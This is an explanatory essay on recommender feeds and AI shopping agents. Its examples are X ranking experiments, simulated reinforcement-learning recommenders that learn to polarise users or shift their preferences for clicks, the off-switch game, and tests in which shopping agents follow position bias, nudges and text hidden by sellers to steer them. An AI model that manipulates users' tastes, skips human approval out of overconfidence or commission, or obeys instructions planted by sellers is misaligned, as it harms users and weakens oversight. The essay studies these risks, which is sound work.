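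| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The second column is not roughly the negative of the first, as it would be if switching off reversed the effects of switching on. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or how warmly they felt towards the two parties.

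The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one (27% against 22%) and fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%). It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they returned to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

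This is a plausible explanation of why switching off the ranked feed had so little effect, and it may also help explain why attitudes didn't change in Meta's 2020 experiment with chronological feeds. However, Gauthier and colleagues didn't switch the same people on and then off. The people who switched off had already chosen or accepted the ranked feed, and may differ from those who had deliberately avoided it. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups could differ in other ways, such as how much they value control.

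Nora can still avoid the ranking of today's posts by using a chronological feed, but she may follow some of the accounts in it only because the ranking once showed them to her.

### Clicks, surveys and what each leaves out

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because survey answers may not predict behaviour. Clicks can also reveal tastes that a person might not be able to describe, such as an unusual combination of interests.

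Some actions are better evidence than others of what users value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in the users' feeds expressed. The table shows the average correlation between people's own values and those in the posts they reacted to.

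| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values reasonably well, but replies hardly matched them. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, yet Twitter's revised 2023 formula gave them 27 times the weight of likes. Posts from accounts people followed also matched their values (0.30), while posts that X's algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15).

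Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the system responds by showing them similar posts. This explanation fits the results but remains unproven, because the study had data on only 961 actions, by 149 people, and didn't test the explanation by changing anyone's feed. A replication found the same gap between the parties, but the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly instead of going against them.

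Ignoring behaviour altogether would therefore be a mistake. X could keep the current weight on likes and reposts, and either give replies less weight or try to distinguish friendly replies from angry ones.

Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may report what they aspire to like. Netflix members, for example, gave five stars to worthy documentaries while they watched silly films. But if participants in the Twitter audit had only been trying to sound respectable, they would probably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on themselves. Their answers look more like sincere partisanship, which makes them better evidence of what participants wanted, although ranking posts by those answers would be worse for public debate.

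Platforms also reply that they already look beyond engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer survey questions about them. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. X's 2026 code includes a place for a survey in the feed, and predictions of blocks, mutes and "Not interested" clicks already lower a post's score.

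The ranking formula can include a predicted survey answer as another term, much as it can include a written request, and the effect of each depends on its weight. According to Milli and colleagues, engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are too rare to predict well.

Platforms funded by advertising also have more reason than subscription services to favour engagement, but this may conflict less with what users want than it seems. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

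### A conflict that nobody had to intend

The audit's results could have come about without anyone at Twitter wanting angrier users. If people often reply to what annoys them, a system that predicts replies accurately and weights them heavily will show people annoying posts. An engineer could have built such a system while sincerely believing that replies were a sign of interest.

The evidence doesn't rule out political intent either. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

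Good intentions are also a weaker defence once a company knows about the problem. People choose the weights, and anyone at X can read the audit. If the company still weights replies heavily after that, it is choosing to accept the side effects, even if nobody wants them.

Whether the feed works against its users' interests depends on how much its objective conflicts with what is good for them, and on how easily they can notice, refuse and undo what it does. The conflict seems real but modest. People wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, but they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and neither switch in the 2023 experiment significantly changed how satisfied people were with their lives.

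The mismatch between people's values and the posts X promoted is hard to notice. Epstein and colleagues found that it was considerably larger than people thought. Users can refuse these recommendations fairly easily by switching to the "Following" feed, although Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that "For You" is the default for everyone.

The hardest part of overriding X's ranked feed is undoing its effects, which is the main reason the feed comes closer to acting against its users' interests than a row of films on Netflix does. Nora can leave the ranked feed in a second, but to undo its influence on what she sees, she would also have to unfollow the accounts she would never have chosen without it, if she can still tell which those are.

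## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

X's ranked feed moved some users' political opinions slightly, but nobody has shown that it promoted conservative posts to change anyone's views. A recommender could learn to change people's preferences because doing so gets more clicks. Researchers have built simulated recommenders that do this. Experiments on real people have found only small changes in opinion, although they don't rule out larger ones over longer periods.

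### Russell's claim and an early objection

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised this worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media algorithms typically try to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the way to do this "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people things they already like clicking on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so an algorithm gains by making its users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

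A blog post that quotes this passage, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. The post also distinguishes new preferences from new information, since a viewer who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without any change in her tastes.

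Russell's argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the system's design or training rewards it for later clicks. A system that only picks whatever a user is most likely to click on now gains nothing from changing what she will click on next month.

### Predicting one click and planning for many

A predictor estimates the chance that a user will click on each item, given what the system knows about her now, and the service shows her the item with the highest chance. A long-horizon recommender instead tries to maximise a total over many steps:

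total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation (such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise), r₂ the reward from the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Engineers usually train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which choices lead to the largest total.

A recommendation can add to this total directly, if the user clicks on it, or indirectly, if seeing it makes her more likely to click on later ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that the indirect effect works by changing the user's preferences, which the system normally doesn't represent. It only has to learn that some sequences of recommendations get more clicks than others.

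Suppose a service will show Nora two videos. She likes gardening videos and isn't very interested in angry political clips, but seeing one of those clips would make her much more likely to click on another.

| First video | Chance of a click now | Best chance of a click next | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Political | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A predictor shows her the gardening video. A system that maximises the two-step total shows her the political clip, which loses 0.2 expected clicks now and gains 0.3 later. If later clicks are discounted by a factor γ, the political clip still gives the higher total whenever γ is above 2/3. If the effect lasts, the advantage grows with the number of steps. Over ten videos, the predictor expects 5 clicks in total and the maximising system expects 7.5.

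The noise objection is weaker for a large service. Suppose showing Nora the political clip reduces her expected clicks by 0.2 at first, but raises her chance of clicking on each of the next 100 videos by half a percentage point. The net gain is 0.3 clicks, while chance alone makes the number of clicks on 100 videos vary by about 5. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to detect the gain reliably, and more if their tastes differed. A platform with hundreds of millions of users has plenty of data for that. Finding the right sequence of videos among the enormous number of possible ones is harder.

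The same table could describe a viewer who discovers that she loves opera. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that changing the story in their examples without changing the mathematics can make an influence that seemed sinister look welcome.

### Selection can reward influence too

Engineers could try to avoid the problem by training a system to optimise only the next response. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can fail. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the goal stays the same.

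One test of this was a simple game that a program plays against its own past choices. A program that cooperates loses 0.5 points in the current round and gains 1 point in the next. A program that optimizes only for the current round should never cooperate, and programs given ordinary training rarely did.

The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning. In large populations, the copies often learned to cooperate. A copy that had cooperated earlier was receiving the benefits at the time of selection, so it was more likely to survive.

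Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who weren't interested in the top article became less likely to come back. The recommender was trained to predict clicks. Population-based training with 20 copies made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left, so a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

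Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation. They found that the training method made the shifts larger, but only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. They also tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

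Companies select among algorithms in a similar way. Netflix's engineers, for instance, kept the variants that improved retention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that repeated retraining and tuning could favour systems that influence users over the long term, even if each system is trained only on short-term measures.

### Thirty political articles

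Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a separate chance of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side raises her chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on experiments in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes made people more polarised.

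The recommender used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each possible choice. It had data on how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on, but not on her underlying chances of clicking.

The recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to users who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrist articles to centrist users, whom it couldn't polarise. It also used these strategies on types of user that were absent from its training.

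The starting figures show why this could increase clicks. If the strong left user sees only left-wing articles and her chances of clicking never change, the recommender expects 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If 10 right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance to 75%, it would expect 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16. Even if the change took 16 right-wing articles, the recommender would still expect slightly more than 12 clicks.

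But in the full simulation, a much cruder strategy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their system kept learning to polarise users when a less harmful strategy did about as well. The result also suggests that a company could avoid polarising users without losing much reward, at least in this simulation.

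The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not how common these opportunities are, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built one into it. Real people read about many subjects and change their minds for reasons unrelated to a feed. The researchers also used a simple version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy, while commercial systems use more complicated versions without that guarantee.

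### Measuring a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict such effects before releasing a recommender. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to estimate users' preferences and how they would change under a different recommender. Because users' real preferences cannot be observed, the researchers tested the method on simulated users.

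The method also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues used two. The first measures how much users would have valued the items they chose if they had kept their original preferences. The second measures how much they would have valued those items if their preferences had undergone "natural" shifts, the researchers' term for shifts under random recommendations. The penalised systems in the table were trained to score well on both standards as well as on engagement.

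| Value of the chosen items, by | Next-step system | Long-horizon system | Penalised next-step system | Penalised long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's preferences to the same point, where their choices were easier to predict. The items users ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. The next-step system had no incentive to influence users, but it still moved their preferences in the same direction, though less far.

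The penalty mostly prevented these shifts, but the penalised long-horizon system got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss. The loss is slight compared with the next-step system, which did only 8% better than the penalised one, but a company already using the unpenalised long-horizon system might not consider a 30% drop slight.

The results were similar when the researchers trained the penalised system using only their neural network's estimates. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but made the ordinary long-horizon system look less harmful than it was. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would manipulate people, and that real preferences are more complicated. Random recommendations are also an odd proxy for how preferences would change naturally, since someone who stopped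 using a service wouldn't spend the time looking at random videos.

### What experiments on real people have found

Showing people false predicted ratings can change the ratings they give, and X's ranked feed changed some political opinions. The best-known test of recommendations on a video service found less of an effect.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, people watched or skipped a first video, then chose up to four more from sets of four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

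The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and which sequence they watched also made little difference to their attitudes. The one exception was that conservatives moved slightly to the right, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, an account from CSSLab, where some of the researchers work. The researchers assigned moderates' first video at random, and it did affect their opinions, so the experiments could detect some changes.

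This is good evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises large numbers of people. It also counts against the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, under which people who saw more from the opposing side should have become more polarised.

However, participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. With 2,000 people in each of two groups, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. If a session moved people by 0.01, researchers would almost certainly miss it. Whether such an effect matters depends on how long it lasts. If a tenth of the accumulated effect faded each day, daily sessions would eventually move people by about 0.1 standard deviations. If half faded each day, the total would never exceed 0.02. In a 2023 draft of *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and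 colleagues acknowledged practical limits on the size of effect an academic experiment can detect.

Liu and colleagues also can't rule out strong effects on a small group of vulnerable people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube. Their recommendations followed a fixed rule. A system that learned from its results could look for whatever influenced each person most, which might be very different from showing them one video after another about gun control.

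Studies that measure opinions on policy may also miss how feeds affect people. Commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment that altered people's X feeds during the 2024 American election, an expert concluded that changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see measurably affects their feelings about the other side. That experiment, too, measured only short-term effects, at a time when people were unusually emotional about politics.

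Longer studies are harder to interpret because the recommender and the user are both learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed more reminder videos to people who were active late at night. Their responses could become training data and affect the system's recommendations after the campaign. If one of these people later watches more of the promoted kind of video, viewing figures alone can't show whether her tastes have changed or the system has become better at estimating an interest she already had.

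### Services that reward long-term use

At least two large services are known to use rewards that look beyond the next click. Netflix's GenRec gives more weight to plays that tend to bring members back. Pinterest, where people save and share images, uses a similar method in several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Its rewards cover deeper engagement later in a session, signs of negative engagement, and whether people start using Pinterest beyond their established interests. In online tests, these rewards consistently improved measures of engagement and retention.

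The last of Pinterest's rewards explicitly favours a change in what people do. It might encourage someone who came for recipes to start planning a garden, which they may well appreciate. Unlike the simulated systems, Pinterest's doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. It predicts the later benefit of showing an item and balances this against immediate engagement. A system like this could still favour items that change people if those items tend to precede heavier use.

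Other companies have gone further towards reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to use it, and the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites work by YouTube and Meta among examples of reinforcement learning that improved the performance of real services. These reports don't show that any of the systems has learned to change its users' tastes.

One original reason for adopting long-term measures was to reduce clickbait. A system that maximises immediate clicks tends to promote misleading headlines, even if people regret clicking on them and stop coming back. A longer horizon discourages this, but it also gives the system more time to benefit from changing its users. Shortening the horizon again isn't a complete solution because it brings back clickbait.

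### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four questions relevant to whether a system manipulates people. The table applies them to the simulated recommender that polarised its users, as if those users were real.

| Test | Question | The political recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the user increase the system's reward in training? | Yes, because polarised users click more |
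| Intent | Does the system pursue that effect systematically, as if it had planned it? | Yes. It adapts to each type of user and leaves the centrist alone |
| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | Probably. A run of opposing articles could look like an attempt at balance |
| Harm | Would she have been better off otherwise? | Probably, if becoming more partisan is bad for her |

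In the sense used here, a system can intend to change users' preferences without having a mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a suitable test, which is whether the system would have learned to make the same recommendations if those recommendations had no effect on preferences. If it would, any influence is a side effect. Without that effect, their system would have had no reason to show right-wing articles to left-wing users, except to find out what kind of users they were.

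The other tests are harder to apply. Users may not know whether they understand a system, and asking whether it has changed them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence tends to be more manipulative, but warns against linking the two too closely. For example, someone may know exactly how an app keeps her scrolling and still be unable to stop.

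People change without recommenders too, so judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Treating all influence as harmful would condemn a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's understanding. A user can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a video service that she wants to become more interested in mathematics.

A long-horizon recommender therefore acts against its user when it gains from a change that leaves her worse off, and she can't easily see that it is causing the change. Intent makes little difference to how much she loses, but it matters more when engineers try to prevent the change, because a system that reliably pursues an effect is likely to find another way to produce it if they block the first.

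No outside researchers have shown that a deployed recommender meets all four tests. Such researchers rarely have the access they need, and companies have little reason to publish evidence against themselves. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their systems had learned to exploit people's reactions. But such content may also spread because many people want it and many others produce it.

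### When the user no longer wants to override

All the usual overrides depend on a user wanting something other than what the system recommends. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total is zero over two steps and positive over three or more, so over these longer periods a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions at each step will always convert him.

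Bob could have rejected the first recommendation. Once he has changed, he can still search for something else, press "Not interested" or close his account, but he has no reason to. A survey wouldn't reveal a problem, because he would sincerely say that he likes his recommendations. This is worse than the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the user's reflective side still objects to the extra scrolling and can delete the app the next morning.

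Holding Bob to his original preferences isn't a general solution. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the system keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or made the system so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.

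Users are easier to protect before a recommender changes them. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take their answers into account. A service could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Meta might not like the answers, because it earns more when people spend more time there.

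Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less recommended content to limit how far their opinions drift. Under some conditions in the model, they are better off than people who keep consuming the same amount, even though they give up content they would have enjoyed. In practice, a person would have to notice her opinions drifting and still object to the drift.

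*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total. The limits apply to the difference between the person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline. As a made-up example, suppose that 40% of the videos Nora chose would be long ones under the baseline, but with the recommender the figure falls to 38%, 35% and then 31% over three months. The gaps of 2, 5 and 9 percentage points add up to 16, so a total limit of 15 would stop the system in the third month, even if she hadn't noticed any of the monthly changes.

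Someone still has to choose the baseline and the limit, and decide whether Nora can raise the limit later. If she can, a system that has changed her preferences may also have changed her mind about the limit. If she can't, the limit will sometimes hold her to a preference she has good reason to abandon.

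## Assistants that buy on the user's behalf

Even a recommender that changes its users' tastes leaves them to decide what to play or buy. If Nora ignores a list of recommended kettles, she spends nothing. An assistant that shops for her can choose a kettle and pay for it, so she may not discover a mistake until the kettle arrives.

### What assistants can buy in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay with a card the user has stored. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, the user can review the items and total cost, then approve the purchase with her face or fingerprint. Only a limited number of American subscribers have the feature so far. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and a way to approve certain kinds of purchase in advance.

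Other companies also require the user's approval by default. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, now lets agents fill in and submit the checkout form only after the buyer has authorised the order, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*. In October Walmart announced separate profiles for agents on its customers' accounts. The Polish overview *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* says customers will approve each purchase unless they let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for approval below the limit.

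An agent can search, compare, fill a basket and enter an address by itself, but it usually cannot pay without the user. As recently as January 2026, people buying through chatbots could mostly buy only one product at a time, according to Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026).

Many shoppers don't want AI to buy things without their approval. Inc. Russia reports a YouGov survey of more than 3,000 people in the United States and Britain who buy clothes and sports goods. Of these, 53% would never let AI buy for them, and only 7% would accept a purchase they hadn't approved first. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for about 0.4% of the world's online purchases, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

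Agents also can't shop everywhere, so the best offer an agent can find may not be the best available. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, and other companies, including eBay and United Airlines, restrict or block agents.

### The principal-agent problem

A homeowner who hires a builder can't easily tell whether the roof needs replacing, and the builder earns more by replacing it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the homeowner) relies on an agent (the builder) who knows more than she does, whom she can't watch closely, and whose interests may differ from hers.

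A shopping assistant raises the same difficulties. It may compare forty kettles and show Nora only one. She could check its work by repeating the search, but that would take the time she was trying to save. Merchants may also be paying the company that runs the assistant. When OpenAI launched an earlier checkout feature in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay it a small fee for each completed purchase, according to CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool*. Such a fee gives OpenAI a reason to want Nora to buy something. If some shops paid more than others, OpenAI would also have a reason to favour those shops. This doesn't show that fees have influenced ChatGPT's suggestions.

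Employers can use wages and bonuses to try to align employees' interests with their own. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no inherent conflict with the person it serves. Conflict arises because nobody can write down an objective that gives the right answer in every situation. A commercial shopping assistant can have both problems, since its objective may be incomplete and the company that runs it has interests of its own.

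### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game to work out when a machine should let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and wait for her to allow or forbid it. It is designed to do what is most valuable to her, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose an assistant has found a coat for Nora. There is a 0.7 chance that buying it is worth +10 to her and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the lining makes her itch. Buying nothing is worth 0.

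value of buying at once = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

value of asking = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The second line assumes that Nora judges correctly, so she approves the good coat and refuses the bad one. Asking is worth 6 more than buying at once, which is the expected loss that her refusals prevent. The assistant doesn't need a separate rule to defer, because asking is the best way to achieve its aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a user who judges correctly, asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

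Real users make mistakes. If Nora gives the wrong answer with probability e, she refuses some good coats and approves some bad ones:

value of asking = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than buying at once as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the assistant should ask her even if she would be wrong four times out of ten.

Nora does slightly better under the paper's own model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She approves a purchase worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic judgement. With β at 10, she would wrongly refuse the good coat 27% of the time and wrongly approve the bad one 12% of the time, and asking her would be worth 4.4.

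Answering questions also takes time and attention. If she values that time and attention at c, asking is better only while e is below (6 − c)/13. The threshold drops from 0.46 when c is 0 to 0.31 when c is 2, and when c is 6, even a perfect answer isn't worth asking for.

### When the reason to ask disappears

The argument depends on the assistant's uncertainty. If it is sure the coat is worth +10, it expects 10 from buying and 10 × (1 − e) from asking, so asking gains nothing and loses value if the user can make mistakes. Sometimes the assistant is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

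An overconfident assistant may buy without asking when a question would have helped. Suppose it puts the chance of a good purchase at 0.95 when the true chance is 0.7. It values buying at once at 8.5 and asking at 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is Nora's error rate, so it skips the question if it thinks she errs more than about 10% of the time. Asking would have helped her at any error rate up to 46%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a person who makes mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't just make an assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then be little use for choosing anything.

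The assistant also has no reason to ask if it has a different objective, such as maximising commissions. At a commission of 1 per sale, it gets 1 by buying at once but only 0.7 on average by asking, because Nora refuses three coats in ten. Her refusal contains no information relevant to that goal.

A mixed objective is probably more realistic. Suppose the assistant maximises the value to Nora plus a bonus of k for each sale. Buying at once is then worth 1 + k and asking is worth 7 + 0.7k, so asking is better until k exceeds 20. A small commission therefore leaves the reason to ask intact, but it can still change what the assistant proposes. If one coat is worth 8 to Nora and another is worth 7 but pays a bonus of 2, the assistant proposes the second. She approves it, because a coat worth 7 is better than no coat. (If the bonus depended on her purchases over several years, the assistant could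 also gain by changing her tastes, as the simulated recommenders did.)

The game leaves out other ways of learning what Nora wants, but a real assistant could look through her past orders before deciding whether to bother her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Today's shopping assistants aren't known to make the game's calculation before each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step is built into the product, which is safer for the user than relying on the agent to decide to ask.

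### Obeying a mistaken order

Sometimes the user gives an order and the assistant has to decide whether to follow it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a machine that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it calculates is best for her. They prove that if the inferring machine has an accurate model of her and makes the best use of it, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two behave identically only if she never gives a mistaken order.

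Suppose Nora orders a box of 20 dishwasher tablets every fortnight, although a box of 100 costs much less per tablet. If she hasn't noticed the bigger box, an assistant that buys it instead saves her money. As the assistant learns more about her, it disobeys more often, until it follows her orders only when they are her best option.

But perhaps Nora has a tiny kitchen. If the assistant's model includes price and quality but not storage space, it can't explain why anyone would order the small box, so the assistant will treat her order as a mistake and keep sending her boxes she has no room for. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a machine whose model lacked something the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A machine whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that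 always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the machine to detect that its model of the person is missing something. The machine obeys the first ten or so orders while checking whether the model can explain each one. If the model often fails, the machine keeps obeying. In the long run, the researchers would like machines to decide intelligently when to obey, but until machines have better models of people, they should err on the side of obedience.

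### What shopping agents choose

Both theories assume that the machine is competent at pursuing the user's interests. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this assumption with a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, added labels at random, varied prices and ratings, and asked three AI models to choose something that would suit a typical person. The table shows how the chance of selection changes for a product that starts at 10%. The figures for the top row are calculated from the coefficients in the paper.

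| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |

The researchers assigned product positions at random, so position was unrelated to quality. A seller whose product moved to the top row could still roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 buying it less often. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced this effect.

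All three models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" label. But sellers pay for adverts largely to get a better position, and if a product moved to the top row and also got the label, its chance of selection would still rise from 10% to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without changing the product itself, its market share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 24 percentage points.

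The experiment had no detailed product pages and no human shoppers for comparison, and people favour the top of a page too. Its exact figures are probably out of date, because a single update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. The general problem remains, though. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operate websites through the screen and found them highly susceptible to nudges. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best on the models but didn't make them immune.

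*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market where both customers and businesses had agents. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors that met requirements such as a particular dish and live music, and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents before paying. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. This does no harm when the first offer is the best, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for offering better food or lower prices.

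When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but a user might reasonably expect an agent to find those matches itself.

Some of the simulated businesses cheated by claiming awards they hadn't won or by hiding text in their descriptions that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the business that cheated.

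A more recent test by the payment company Visa suggests that ordinary mistakes are still common. Realtid reports that 22 models from 12 developers failed in about 43% of their attempts at shopping tasks. In more than half of the failures, and therefore in more than one attempt in five, the agent bought something that didn't meet the user's requirements.

### Assistants with sponsors

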